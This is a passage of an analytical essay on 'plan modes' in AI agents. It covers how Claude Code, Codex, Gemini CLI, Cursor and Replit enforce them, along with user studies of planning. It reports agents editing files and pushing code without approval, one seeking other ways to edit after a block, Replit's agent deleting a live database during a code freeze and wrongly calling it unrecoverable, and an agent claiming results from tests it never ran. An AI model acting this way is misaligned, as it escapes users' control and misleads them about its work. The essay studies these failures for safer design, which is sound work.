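A toggle that always shows the correct mode may still not indicate what the agent can do in that mode. For example, Plan mode in the January 2026 version of Cursor had all its tools enabled, and Chat in ChatGPT can use a connected mailbox.

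The FAA's advice suggests what a more informative display for the office assistant could look like. The messages below are invented.

| What the cockpit display should show | Equivalent message from the office assistant |
| --- | --- |
| What the system is doing now | "Planning. I can read your mail but can't send any." |
| What it will do next | "If you approve, I will email two suppliers." |
| Its target | "Cancel the delivery on Friday 12 June." |
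| A change of mode | "I can now send email. You approved this at 10:42." |
| A mode that failed to engage | "I haven't started. Press Run to send these emails." |

The last message is for a user who types "go ahead" in plan mode, assumes the work has begun and leaves. The others help people who can see which mode is on but don't know what it allows, so a brighter "Plan" label would not help them.

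These messages help only if they are true, so the software would have to generate them from the tools and permissions in force at that moment, not from the mode's name or the language model's account of what it can do. They also have to be short, because an agent may have dozens of tools and few people would read a complete list before every request. The most useful detail is probably whether the agent can send, delete or buy anything without asking.

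### Moving the cue to where people look

Researchers have also tested a cockpit display that puts mode information next to the numbers pilots already watch. The display in *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance* (Li, Horn and colleagues, 2020) was based on that of a Boeing 777, which shows the modes as text at the top, away from the speed, altitude and heading. Pilots may have to read and interpret several of these labels to find out whether the automation is controlling the airspeed. The new display kept the text but added a green border around each value that the automation was controlling. The border stayed for as long as the automation had control, whereas the highlight on the standard display disappears after ten seconds.

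Twenty people with 40 to 11,000 hours of flight experience watched a simulated approach to London's Gatwick airport on both versions. They had to call out every change of ten knots in speed or 100 feet in altitude, and every change in the mode labels. The automation made several changes that pilots would not normally expect on an approach.

| Measure | Standard display | With green borders |
| --- | --- | --- |
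| Mode changes called out, on average | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Average rating of mental demand | 58 | 51 |
| Average rating of own performance | 61 | 77 |

The approach contained six changes to individual labels. Assuming the researchers counted each one separately, participants called out about 58 percent of them on the standard display and 80 percent with the borders. With the borders, their eyes also rested on each point for about 17 percent less time, which Li and colleagues interpret as a sign that the information was easier to take in.

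The test was easier than real flying in one respect, because the participants knew they had to report mode changes and so had a reason to look for them. They watched the approach but did not fly it, and the researchers scored whether they noticed a change in the text, not whether they understood it. The borders might help more in normal flight, when pilots look at the mode labels less, or pilots might stop noticing them after a few weeks. Li and colleagues warn that a prominent cue can distract pilots from other information.

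In an office assistant, the message to the suppliers corresponds to the airspeed, because it is what the user reads and corrects. The assistant could mark the message "Not sent", then change the mark to "Sent at 10:43" when it sends the message. A user who believes act mode is on would see from "Not sent" that the suppliers have heard nothing, even if the assistant's reply begins "I've written to both suppliers". These marks wouldn't stop a user who wrongly believes plan mode is on from sending the next message. That user needs to see "Run" beside the words they are typing before they press Enter.

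## How plan modes are built and what enforces them

A "Plan" label is accurate only if something stops the agent from acting while the label is showing. Depending on the product, that may be an instruction to the model, a limit on the model's tools, or a restriction in the system the agent runs on, and users can rarely tell which from the screen.

### What happens if the model tries to edit

Suppose the office assistant is in plan mode, and the delivery schedule is a file on the user's computer. The user types "take Friday's delivery off the schedule". The assistant should propose deleting one line, but the model misreads the request and tries to delete it immediately.

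If plan mode is only an instruction, the application does not enforce it. The application adds a paragraph to the conversation forbidding edits but still offers the model the tool that edits files. If the model calls that tool, the application runs the call.

An application can limit tools by leaving the editing tool off the list it sends to the model, or by checking the mode when the model calls the tool and returning an error. Either way, the model can't use the editing tool to delete the line from the schedule. But the developer has to account for every tool that could change the file. Many agents can run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer, and a shell command can delete the line too.

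A restriction in the operating system covers both routes. The agent runs in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. It can read the schedule there but not write to it, so neither the editing tool nor the shell command can change it. But a sandbox on the user's computer can't control a mailbox on somebody else's server. To stop the agent from emailing suppliers, a developer could give it a mailbox connection with permission to read but not send.

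In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, plan mode and the sandbox are separate settings. Vaughan (2026), in *Planning Mode in Practice*, reports that plan mode is only an instruction in the prompt. He finds that the model almost always obeys it, but he recommends planning on a throwaway branch for high-stakes work. Under OpenAI's *plan prompt (#9975)*, a revision of that instruction, the model should treat a request to carry out the plan as a request to plan the work, however the user phrases it. If the model follows this rule, it should keep planning even when the user says "Go ahead."

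OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox that limits what the model's commands can do and an approval policy that determines when Codex must ask the user. With a read-only sandbox and approvals on request, Codex needs the user's permission to edit a file. With approvals set to "never" in that sandbox, it can only read. OpenAI recommends read-only mode for planning without making changes. For folders under version control, however, Codex normally recommends a sandbox that lets it write to the project, so if a user turns on plan mode and changes nothing else, only the plan-mode instruction keeps Codex from editing files there.

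The sandbox applies to commands. For connected apps, Codex can ask for approval when a tool is labeled as having side effects, so a mail tool whose maker forgot the label might not trigger a request.

### Deciding which tools only read

Limits on tools only work if someone has sorted the tools correctly, which is harder when the tools come from outside services. Many agents connect to these services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models tools. According to Continue's *What is Plan mode?*, the coding assistant's plan mode removes the tools for editing files and running commands but keeps all MCP tools. If one of those can send email, Continue could email the suppliers while planning.

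Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, has a stricter *Plan Mode*. It allows only listed tools, including those for reading files and searching. MCP tools must be read-only, and by default the user must confirm each use. Google's example of a rule that skips this confirmation relies on a label called "readOnlyHint", so a tool wrongly labelled as read-only could run without confirmation.

A plan mode can also block too much. Salesforce's *Agentforce Vibes 4.3.0* (2026) describes a coding tool whose plan mode had been blocking harmless lookups, so the agent had to plan changes to a system it couldn't fully inspect. The agent can now query a customer's records and settings while planning, but plan mode still blocks writes, deployments and shell commands that do more than read.

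### Claude Code in 2025 and now

In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2025), who rarely used plan mode, examined how Anthropic's agent implemented it. He found a fairly short prompt with recurring reminders, not the read-only tools he had assumed.

1. The user pressed Shift+Tab, or the agent called a tool that put it into plan mode. Either way, Claude Code added text forbidding edits and any tool that did more than read, and stating that this overrode all other instructions.
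2. The text also set out four phases of work, from understanding the request to writing a final plan.
3. The agent wrote its plan to an ordinary text file, apparently with the same tool it used to edit code. This was the only file the instructions allowed it to change.
4. The agent called another tool to signal that it had finished. Claude Code read the plan from the file and asked the user to approve it.

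The agent needs the editing tool to write the plan file, which is a practical reason to keep the tool available. Gemini CLI also lets its agent write a plan, but its software allows the agent to write only to text files in designated plan folders.

Ronacher found no enforcement beyond the prompt. A month earlier, Anthropic's developer page *SDK Permissions* had described plan mode as limited to read-only tools, but noted that the SDK did not yet support the mode. Ronacher normally ran Claude Code with every permission granted, so he may not have seen safeguards that applied to users who granted fewer. He recalled that an early version of plan mode constantly asked him for approval.

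He concluded that he could get similar planning behaviour by pasting a version of the prompt into an ordinary conversation. He couldn't easily reproduce the dialog at the end, where the user approves the plan.

Claude Code now enforces plan mode more strictly. According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, a fixed rule blocks edits until the user approves the plan. Where Auto mode is available, a second model reviews shell commands by default and allows or blocks them. Otherwise, Claude Code asks the user about any command outside a built-in list of read-only ones.

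The one large exception is an interactive terminal session where Bypass permissions is available, because Claude Code doesn't enforce the blocks there. The model still has instructions not to edit, but if it tries, the edit goes through without a prompt. This happens even when Bypass permissions isn't active. A user can start Claude Code with an option that adds it to the list of modes, switch to plan mode, and have no more protection than Ronacher found. Anthropic lists one status message for plan mode, "plan mode on", with no variant for these sessions. This fits Joshi and colleagues' definition of a hidden mode.

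The exception doesn't apply to the chat panel in VS Code, so for the same user, plan mode could be enforced in one window and be only an instruction to the model in another.

### Who can start the handoff

Products also differ in how the agent leaves plan mode and what it carries over. Besides the pages already named, the table uses Cursor's *Plan mode*, a help page, and explanations from Cursor's staff.

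| Product | What prevents an edit in plan mode | Who can start the work | What carries over | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | A block on edits, with the exception above | The user, by approving the plan or changing mode | The plan and usually the conversation; the user picks the new permission mode | Anthropic |
| Gemini CLI | A list of allowed tools | The user; in scripted runs, the software approves automatically | The plan, and approvals the user gave while planning | Google |
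| CoCo Desktop | Read-only access to files, commands and databases | The user, by clicking Build; the agent can propose it | The plan, including the user's edits to it | Snowflake |
| Cursor, early 2026 | Mainly instructions | The user, by clicking Build; the agent can also request a switch, which a setting can approve automatically | The plan and the conversation | Cursor |
| Excel prototype | A planning agent with no editing tools | The user, by clicking "Execute Plan" | The conversation and a plan the acting agent can read | Kumar and colleagues |

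In Gemini CLI, the agent has to reach an informal agreement with the user before it presents a final plan. It could misjudge whether the user has agreed, as Cursor's agent did when it misread Baumgarten's "let's use it". But according to Google's description of the tool that ends plan mode, the user then formally approves the plan. If the agent misreads a remark as agreement, the user sees an approval dialog too early, and no files change.

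That protection disappears when developers run Gemini CLI from a script, with no one to answer questions. The software then approves the handoff automatically and switches to what Google calls YOLO mode, in which the agent carries out the plan without asking. Google's example starts Gemini CLI in plan mode and asks it to analyse some data and "suggest improvements". A developer could reasonably expect a list of suggestions, but the agent can go on to make the changes if it decides its plan is ready.

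In Claude Code, Shift+Tab normally changes the mode, but when the approval dialog is open, it approves the plan. Anthropic advises pressing Escape first. A user who presses Shift+Tab to leave plan mode just as the dialog appears could approve a plan they haven't read. While Gemini CLI is working or showing a dialog, it removes plan mode from the Shift+Tab cycle.

The first option in Claude Code's dialog also depends on the session. It usually approves the plan and starts Auto mode. If Auto mode isn't available, it accepts edits automatically. In a session that started with Bypass permissions enabled, it turns off further prompts. Someone used to choosing the first option can therefore give the agent more freedom than they intended.

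Permissions can also carry over between modes. In Gemini CLI, an approval saved in another mode doesn't apply in plan mode, so a tool the user trusts for building won't run automatically during research. But Google treats an approval saved in plan mode as a deliberate choice to allow the tool in every mode. Plan mode mostly offers read-only tools, which limits the risk, but a user might approve a tool because they are only planning and not expect the approval to last.

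With automatic model selection, Gemini CLI also switches models between planning and execution, using a stronger model to write the plan and a faster one to carry it out. If the plan leaves something vague, the faster model has to fill the gap.

### Two agents in one conversation

Kumar and colleagues began their Excel prototype with a single agent that had instructions for both planning and acting. In early experiments, it sometimes used the wrong tools, trying to edit the spreadsheet during planning and the plan during execution. They don't report how often this happened.

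When acting, the agent had to carry out the user's request immediately and without help, but when planning, it had to ask questions and wait. These two sets of instructions were hard to reconcile, so the team built two agents and gave each only what its job required.

| | Planning agent | Acting agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spreadsheet | Can read | Can read and edit |
| Plan | Can write and display | Can read, and can mark steps as in progress or done |
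| Instructions | For planning only | For carrying out tasks only |
| Conversation | Shared | Shared |

The planning agent and the acting agent look like one assistant to the user because they share a chat pane. They also share a history, so the acting agent can read what the user told the planning agent. If a user types "go ahead" while planning, the planning agent might treat this as approval, but it has no tool for editing the spreadsheet. The acting agent takes over only when the user clicks the button.

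Because the history is shared, old messages can still influence the acting agent. If the user rejected an idea halfway through planning, it remains in the conversation. The plan gives the agent a single current version to follow, and the user can edit it directly before the agent starts work. But the design guarantees only that the planning agent can't edit the spreadsheet, so the acting agent may still depart from the plan.

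### When the label and the agent disagree

A product that relies on instructions can show one mode while the agent behaves as if in another. The label comes from the software's record of the mode, the model is given a text description of it, and the tools may follow a third rule. Besides the uncommanded mode switches described earlier, Cursor's forum has reports of mismatches in both directions.

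| Version of Cursor | Label | Model's instructions | Tools | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Plan | Plan | Could edit | The agent edited files |
| November 2025, after clicking Build | Agent | Apparently still plan | Could edit | The agent wrote reports instead of code |
| March 2026 | Agent | Plan or Ask | Not clear | The agent refused to edit |
| July 2026 | Agent | Apparently agent | Read-only | The software blocked the agent's edits |

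In the December case, reported in *PLAN mode is utterly broken and should be removed (another new problem)*, the agent tried to install software packages while in plan mode and then to delete lines from a working file. The user cancelled the first command, and the second failed because it needed a password. Earlier in the session, the agent had edited files and saved the changes in version control. Cursor's staff confirmed that the limits in plan mode didn't always apply correctly.

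According to the post, a reminder not to edit appeared repeatedly in the conversation, including just before the agent tried to edit. But the reminder also told the model to work out what the user intended and, if the user wanted to begin, to "go ahead and do so". Cursor therefore left the model to decide when planning was over. Codex's prompt avoids this problem by telling the model not to make that judgment from the user's intent.

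Much of the post is analysis that the agent wrote at the user's request, so its theories about the cause are weak evidence. The user later reported a week of heavy use without a recurrence and credited the agents' better understanding of what users wanted. Better models can follow an instruction more reliably, but some users still had the problem. In *Cursor edited a file while in plan mode*, about a version from March 2026, staff again described occasional edits in plan mode as a known issue.

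Violations of plan mode seem to be more likely in long conversations. In *Plan mode triggers code changes*, Cursor's staff explain that the model is more likely to lose track of the restriction as the chat gets longer. They suggested starting a new chat, but the user tried this and it didn't help. In the thread about expiring offers to plan, staff suggested adding a rule that began with the word "CRITICAL" and forbade edits in plan mode. This rule was also an instruction that the model might not follow, though staff said it made violations less frequent.

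The user in *Agent mode thinks its still in plan mode* had the opposite problem. After they clicked Build, the agent wrote in its displayed reasoning that it was still in planning mode and shouldn't act. It produced dozens of documents, and one project ended up with 110, totalling 21,716 lines. It once reported performance gains from tests it had never run. Staff thought the cause was a bug in how Cursor tracked the mode. The workaround was to tell the agent it was now in agent mode.

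For *Mode dropdown shows Agent but assistant is stuck in Plan/Ask mode*, staff explained that the menu could show one mode while the model received the instructions for another. Like a selector switch in a cockpit, the menu correctly showed what the user had selected but could be wrong about how the agent would behave.

Enforcement by software can also fail. In *Cursor IDE Agent chat mode enforcement*, a user approved a plan and selected Agent, but Cursor rejected the edits on the grounds that the chat was in Ask mode. Selecting Agent again and typing "continue" fixed this. Staff couldn't reproduce the problem. The failure wasted time but didn't change anything the user wanted to keep.

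A block on one tool can also lead the model to look for another. Serge Matveenko reported in November 2025 that Cursor's agent had twice tried to act on his corrections to a plan while plan mode was on. It failed, then continued "finding ways to edit files".

### An old plan and a misleading name

GitHub added a plan mode to Copilot CLI, its coding agent for the terminal, in January 2026. GitHub (2026) announced that the agent would ask questions and build a plan before writing any code. The user armaansood soon reported a failure in the product's GitHub repository, in an issue titled *Agent Ignored PLAN Mode and Implemented Without User Approval*. In the affected version, plan mode put a tag in front of the user's message, and the model had instructions not to start work until the user explicitly asked.

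The agent investigated the request and tried to save a plan, but a plan file from an earlier task already existed. It then edited three files and pushed the changes to the shared repository without approval. The user suspected that the old file made the agent treat the request as a continuation of already approved work, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

If that explanation is right, the agent treated the existence of a plan as permission to carry it out. An AI office assistant could make the same mistake if it found last month's plan to cancel a delivery and acted on it. To prevent this, the software could record the user's approval separately from the plan and tie it to a specific version. Reading an old plan would then not unlock the editing tools.

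If the reply in *Planning-Mode outbreak* is right that "Planning" in Google's Antigravity only means more thinking, the setting never barred the agent from acting. The reply recommended telling the agent to make no changes, or adding a standing rule, but both are only instructions.

### The code freeze at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent and declared a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the software. The agent deleted the app's live database anyway. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the agent had clear instructions and didn't ask for confirmation.

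Replit had no frozen mode, so a better mode label would not have helped Lemkin, who believed the project was frozen. He had asked the agent in chat to freeze it, but the agent could still change everything it could change the day before. According to SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, Replit had no planning-only mode at the time, so users could not discuss an idea without risking changes to live code.

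The app's set-up made the damage worse. HackerNoon's *AI coding assistants learn some manners with read only mode* explains that Replit apps used a single database for both development and live customer data. It also reports that Replit restored the data after the agent claimed it was unrecoverable. SaaStr found that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so its claim about recovery was unreliable.

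Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised to separate development databases from live ones. He also said Replit was working on a "planning/chat-only mode" in response to the problem with the freeze.

The first change protects live data even when the agent is free to act. The agent's changes went to a separate development database, and a developer had to move them to the live one, so a mistaken deletion by the agent would destroy test data instead of live data. Plan mode protects a project only while it is on, but it also protects the code, which a separate database does not.

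Replit's current guide describes Plan mode as read-only and says the agent won't change any files, but it doesn't specify what enforces this. In Build mode, the agent saves a checkpoint after each completed task, so users can return to an earlier version.

A user who wants a freeze today can turn on the Plan toggle and not approve any plan. But Build is still the default, and a freeze declared there would again be only an instruction to the agent. Claude Code's Auto mode goes a little further, because the model that reviews actions treats a user's "don't push" as a reason to block a push. However, Anthropic warns that Claude Code doesn't store these limits as rules. The reviewing model rereads them from the conversation each time, so a limit can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to add a deny rule, which the software applies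 in every mode.

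## What planning first does for the work

A plan mode that reliably blocks edits still takes up the user's time, because they have to answer the agent's questions and read the plan before any work gets done. If planning also improved the work, plan mode would be worth having even for people who never lose track of the mode. Otherwise, its only benefit would be preventing errors.

### Budgets, schedules, films and holidays

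Kumar and colleagues tested their Excel prototype in February 2026 with 24 people who used spreadsheets regularly and had some experience with AI tools. Each person did two tasks, one in plan mode and one in act mode, with about 15 minutes for each. Half built a personal budget and a personal schedule from scratch. The others searched large datasets for a film to watch and a holiday to take. The tasks had no right answer, so there were many decisions that people could make in a plan.

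In plan mode, the agent asked clarifying questions and then proposed up to seven one-sentence steps. In act mode, it started work immediately. Both modes used the same language model.

| Average per task | Plan mode | Act mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turns in the conversation | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Minutes | 10.4 | 8.8 |
| Turns spent refining the workbook | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| New requirements from the user | 6.5 | 6.4 |
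| Requirements given in answer to the agent's questions | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Requirements given after seeing the agent's edits | 1.3 | 3.1 |

Participants asked for about the same number of things in both modes, but in plan mode they asked earlier. A person making a budget might name their sources of income when the agent asked about them, instead of noticing a missing row later. Participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions. They also gave more detail about what they had already asked for, mostly in those answers.

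Planning first saved 0.8 of a refinement turn but added about 2.5 turns elsewhere, and the whole task took 18 percent longer. It did reduce computing, with the model generating about 11,000 tokens (small pieces of text) per task in plan mode and 17,000 in act mode. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the drop in refinement. The act agent may also have used more tokens because it built more than it needed to. Its median budget had 10.5 tables, compared with 4.5 in plan mode, but only slightly more content.

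The finished workbooks were otherwise much alike. The researchers compared their contents, such as whether a budget compared planned and actual spending, and which columns people used to choose a film. They didn't check whether anyone kept using the budget, and they didn't grade the formulas, so they could have missed a difference in accuracy. The participants also noticed little difference, with 22 of the 24 very satisfied with their plan-mode workbook and 23 with the other.

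### Controls that few people used

People preferred plan mode on almost every questionnaire item that compared the modes, including which tool they enjoyed more and which they could steer better. Yet only 10 of the 24 changed the first plan at all, and only two edited its steps directly. Six used the button that runs a plan up to a chosen step.

Kumar and colleagues think the controls had value even for people who didn't use them. Fourteen participants praised the ability to edit or rearrange the steps, though only two did so. One compared the plan to a "game plan" that they could add to if something was missing. Kazemitabaar and colleagues had similarly found that ways of steering an AI tool for data analysis made people feel more in control without improving their results.

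People may instead have approved the plans without checking them carefully. Kumar and colleagues also raise this possibility, calling it automation bias, the tendency to go along with what an automated system proposes. The agent chose the questions, people answered them, and most then accepted the plan that came back. The plans may also have needed no changes, because people had already settled the important points in their answers.

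Planting a mistake in the plan would help separate these explanations. If the plan for a household budget left out the rent the user had just mentioned, a user who had read it carefully would probably object. Without such a test, the low rate of editing could mean that users read plans carefully, read them carelessly or don't read them at all.

The evidence that people prefer plan mode is also weaker than it looks. The researchers demonstrated plan mode's controls in a tutorial but introduced act mode more briefly, which may have made planning seem more important. Almost no participants had used a spreadsheet agent before, so they had no settled way of working with one. The tasks were also short. When participants rated their two workbooks separately instead of comparing the tools, the scores were nearly identical.

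The experiment also tested the questions and the plan together. An agent that asked four good questions and then started the task might have provided most of the benefit without showing a plan.

### Plausible plans with mistakes in them

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, gave people plans that contained mistakes. They analysed results from 248 people recruited online, who used an AI assistant for six simulated errands. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, step in while the assistant carried it out, do both, or neither. After seeing each plan, they said whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome.

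Three of the assistant's plans were sound and three were flawed. The table covers the 127 people who could not edit the plans, and its last column covers only those who also could not step in later.

| Errand | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Correct results with no user involvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 84% | 0% |
| Credit card repayment | Flawed | 84% | 78% |
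| Television repair booking | Flawed | 94% | 44% |
| Changing alarms | Sound | 96% | 95% |
| Return flight | Sound | 85% | 98% |
| Week in Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, 87 percent of people trusted a flawed plan and the same share trusted a sound one, so knowing that someone trusted a plan would not have helped predict whether it was sound. Among all 248 participants, the correlation between a plan's quality and people's trust in it was 0.056, where zero means no relationship.

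Some of this trust was reasonable. The credit card plan usually worked despite its flaw. The plan for Japan was sound but nearly always failed, because the assistant tended to choose the wrong itinerary during execution, which nobody could have foreseen from reading the plan. Participants' clearest failure of judgement was on the currency errand. They had recently learned in a tutorial that the assistant could take only one action per step, but the plan put both exchanges into a single step, so one of them never happened. A wrong date or a missing supplier might be easier to spot, since spotting one takes no knowledge of how the assistant works.

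Letting people edit the plans did not make them better at judging which ones to trust. Of the 121 who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Their changes fixed the currency task for only 10 to 13 percent of people and made some good plans worse. The alarms were set correctly for 89 to 95 percent of people who used the plan as it was, but for only 75 to 82 percent of those who could edit it. Average plan quality fell slightly, from 3.8 out of 5 to between 3.6 and 3.7. People who edited plans also found the work more mentally demanding and frustrating, and were less confident in their final plans.

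The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so a product today should produce fewer flawed plans. People may be no better at catching those that remain, since a reader who has seen fifty good plans has little reason to study the next one. Participants also earned a bonus of only five pence for each good plan and each correct result, and might have read more carefully if the 10,000 euros had been their own.

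In a study by He and colleagues, correcting the assistant while it worked helped more reliably than editing its plan, though the benefit was statistically clear only for the Japan trip task. In that task, 23 percent of people who could make such corrections got the right result, compared with 6 percent of those who could not intervene at all.

### Returning to the plan halfway through

Participants in that experiment could not go back to the plan once the assistant had started. One of them wanted to plan, test, observe the result and then plan again. Several research systems allow this.

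Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built Cocoa, a document editor in which scientists and an agent work through a plan together. The agent proposes a list of steps, and the scientist can rewrite any step or take it over. If the second step is a search for papers, for example, the scientist can pause there, delete irrelevant papers, add one the agent missed and rewrite the third step based on the results. The agent then replaces any later steps that no longer make sense.

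Sixteen researchers used Cocoa and an ordinary chat window, both running the same agent, to work on open questions from their own projects. They gave Cocoa a median score of 4 out of 5 for how easily they could steer it, against 3 for the chat, and nobody scored Cocoa lower. Ratings of ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly. With Cocoa, people spent 34 percent of the session just looking at the agent's output, compared with 54 percent with the chat, and spent more of it correcting that output. They edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed.

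The chat window had no plan, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of having a plan from the benefit of returning to it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with an editable plan would have been another strong comparison. Mistakes in their tasks were also easy to correct, because users can rerun a poor literature search.

Seven of the researchers then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects. In the lab, most of them had handed every step to the agent, some out of curiosity and one because time was short. During the week, they kept more steps for themselves, such as reading papers closely or working out what was new about an idea. Seven volunteers are too few to be sure, but the change suggests that a 15-minute test like the one in Excel may underestimate how much people shape a plan once they know the tool.

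*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft web agent that returns to planning when it finds that its plan needs to change, and asks the user to approve the new plan. In a study, 12 people used the agent for an hour while it worked on three errands at once. Seven edited plans before the work started, usually to add a personal preference. Ten tried to change something while the agent was running, with mixed success. Three found it excessive to have to approve a revised plan after asking for the revision themselves. One participant said they were "quite lenient on the plans" because they did not yet clearly understand how the system worked.

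Mozannar and colleagues also measured how often the agent correctly answered 162 research questions, with a second language model playing the user. Accuracy rose from 30 to 52 percent when this simulated user had a human-written solution. The simulated user could comment on the plan, but it could also help when the agent got stuck and supply an answer if the agent had none, so the gain can't all be due to planning. A real user also wouldn't normally have the solution.

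*PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) looked at repairs to a plan that has already gone wrong. Its agent operates ordinary programs through the screen. The user can change only the part of the plan not yet carried out, by rewriting a step, typing an instruction or marking the right button on a screenshot. Working alone, the agent failed wholly or partly on 26 of 38 difficult tasks. With an average of about two user corrections per task, it did better on 23 of those 26, including 17 that it completed fully.

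The helper was the first author, who knew the system very well, and the researchers present the result as an upper limit on what such repairs can achieve. Some of the tasks might also have gone better on a second attempt without help. Six people who tried an early version before the test struggled to understand the plans and the changes to them.

Twenty-three tasks improved, but three still failed. In two of those three, a mistake in the original plan had spread to the steps that depended on it, and fixing one step at a time could not correct it. Reading the plan at the start is therefore still important, even when the user can return to it later.

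Alternating between planning and execution also gives the user more mode changes to track. In the Excel prototype, a plan that runs from start to finish needs one handoff. If the user stops after every step to revise the plan, a seven-step job could need seven, and at each one the user could misjudge whether the agent is waiting or working.

### How often developers plan first

The figures on how much developers use plan modes come from small or unusual samples. *Waypoint* (2026), a study of planning with coding agents, asked 16 participants how often they used a plan mode before letting an agent change code. Eight said often or always, two said sometimes, and six said rarely or never. All but two used AI coding assistants every day, so unfamiliarity with the tools probably doesn't explain the split. The answers are participants' own estimates, and a study about planning may attract people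 who like to plan.

*Codified Context* (2026) covers 283 sessions with a coding agent on one project over 70 days. The project had a written procedure for planning, execution and review, but about 13 percent of sessions followed that sequence. The rest went straight to writing or debugging code. The procedure was the project's own, so the share could be quite different for a product's built-in plan mode.

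*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) summarises a much larger study, in which Tang and colleagues examined 11,579 sessions in Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The study did not count plan modes, but it found that developers rarely set out a task fully at the start and refined their requests as they went. This could mean that most developers would find a planning phase unnatural, or that they would benefit from an agent that asked them a few questions first.

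None of these sources breaks down the use of plan mode by type of task. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) cites a few plan files that developers have left in public code repositories. Two of them are for migrations, in which a project moves from one tool to another. A migration suits planning because it has many dependent steps and a known end state, but two files are too few to show what is typical.

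### Who gains from planning first

The spreadsheet experiment suggests that who benefits from planning first depends on the task. People who built a budget or a schedule strongly preferred plan mode, while those who searched for a film or a holiday were lukewarm about it and in some respects leaned towards act mode. Preferences for planning were also stronger on the two longer tasks, the budget and the holiday.

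Preferences also varied with working style. Nine people wrote unusually detailed requests from the start, in effect planning before they typed, and they enjoyed act mode more. Kumar and colleagues also divided the same 24 people by whether they had asked for refinements in both modes. The nine who had were fairly neutral, whereas the other 15 clearly favoured planning. One participant liked act mode because "You can just change your mind on the fly." These groups are small, and the researchers formed them after seeing how people behaved, so the pattern is only a reasonable guess that needs testing.

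Planning therefore seems to suit someone who has a long job and preferences they haven't yet put into words. It helps less when someone already knows exactly what to ask for, or discovers what they want by looking at a first attempt. For a short errand like changing an alarm, checking a plan may take longer than doing the errand, and He and colleagues found that people could make the plan worse.

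Whether a mistake can be fixed matters at least as much as the length of the job. In act mode, the spreadsheet users made 41 percent of their requests after the agent had edited the workbook, compared with 14 percent in plan mode. These late requests were harmless because the agent could edit the workbook again. If the office assistant had already written to the suppliers, many such requests would have come too late. Making requests earlier saved the spreadsheet users less than one turn each, but it could help far more when the agent can't redo its work. None of these experiments involved real emails or real money, so nobody has measured that benefit.

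Users may not recognise which jobs need a plan. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the agent could help decide, based on the task and how the person works. A wrong guess would probably only slow the user down, as when Claude Code's Auto mode goes back to asking for approval.

### Why approval is weak evidence of checking

Suppose the office assistant plans to cancel the delivery on Friday 19 June, but the user meant 12 June. The user clicks "Execute Plan", and the log records that a person approved the plan at 10:42, which doesn't show that anyone checked the date.

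The figures from He and colleagues show that a user's click to approve a plan may do little to filter out mistakes. If one plan in ten contains a mistake, and users approve 87 percent of both flawed and sound plans, then one in ten approved plans still contains a mistake. If users approved only 40 percent of the flawed plans, the share would fall to about one in twenty. Participants in that experiment were answering a question about trust, not clicking a button to start real work, so the rates in a product could be better or worse.

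They could be worse, because in most plan modes the button that approves the plan also starts the work. People who have read every step will click it, but so will people who are in a hurry or would rather look at the result and fix it afterwards. For a spreadsheet, fixing the result afterwards is often sensible. Venkatesan and colleagues add that a visible plan may encourage people to accept an agent's progress too readily when the agent appears confident.

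An edit is slightly better evidence, because it shows that the user read at least part of the plan. But most of the people who could edit the currency plan left its fatal flaw in place, and a user who changes the greeting in an email to the suppliers may never look at the date.

It is harder to answer a specific question without thinking. If the assistant asks which Friday the user means, only the user can supply the answer, "12 June", and the software can compare it with the date in the plan. The Excel users answered nearly nine out of ten such questions but mostly left the plan unchanged. However, the agent has to identify what to ask, and it may not ask about the date if it is confident that the user means 19 June.

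## Separate modes compared with confirmation, preview and undo

A click on "Execute Plan" shows little about whether the user checked the plan, but a plan mode may still stop an email that the user never meant to send. The argument for separating planning from acting has five premises:

1. The same words can ask for a draft or for an action.
2. An unwanted action costs more than an unwanted draft.
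3. People don't reliably keep track of a hidden state.
4. An explicit mode, enforced by software, reduces unwanted actions.
5. The reduction is worth the extra effort.

All five can be disputed. The most contentious is that adding a mode reduces errors, because Larry Tesler and Jef Raskin spent much of their careers arguing that modes cause errors.

### Whether the words are really ambiguous

A better model might resolve the ambiguity. With the information that the office always reviews letters to suppliers, it could treat "write to the suppliers" as a request for drafts, and it could ask the user when an instruction was unclear. Many users would welcome the question. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 57 percent wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

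An agent can ask for clarification only if it detects the ambiguity. In Claude Code's Auto mode, a model reviews the agent's actions and judges whether the user authorised each one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. The article also describes a user who typed "cancel my job", meaning a computing job. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

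Anthropic tested an early version of the reviewing model on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and the model let 17 percent of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The sample is small and newer models should do better, but no model can reliably infer an intention that the user left out of both the sentence and the surrounding conversation.

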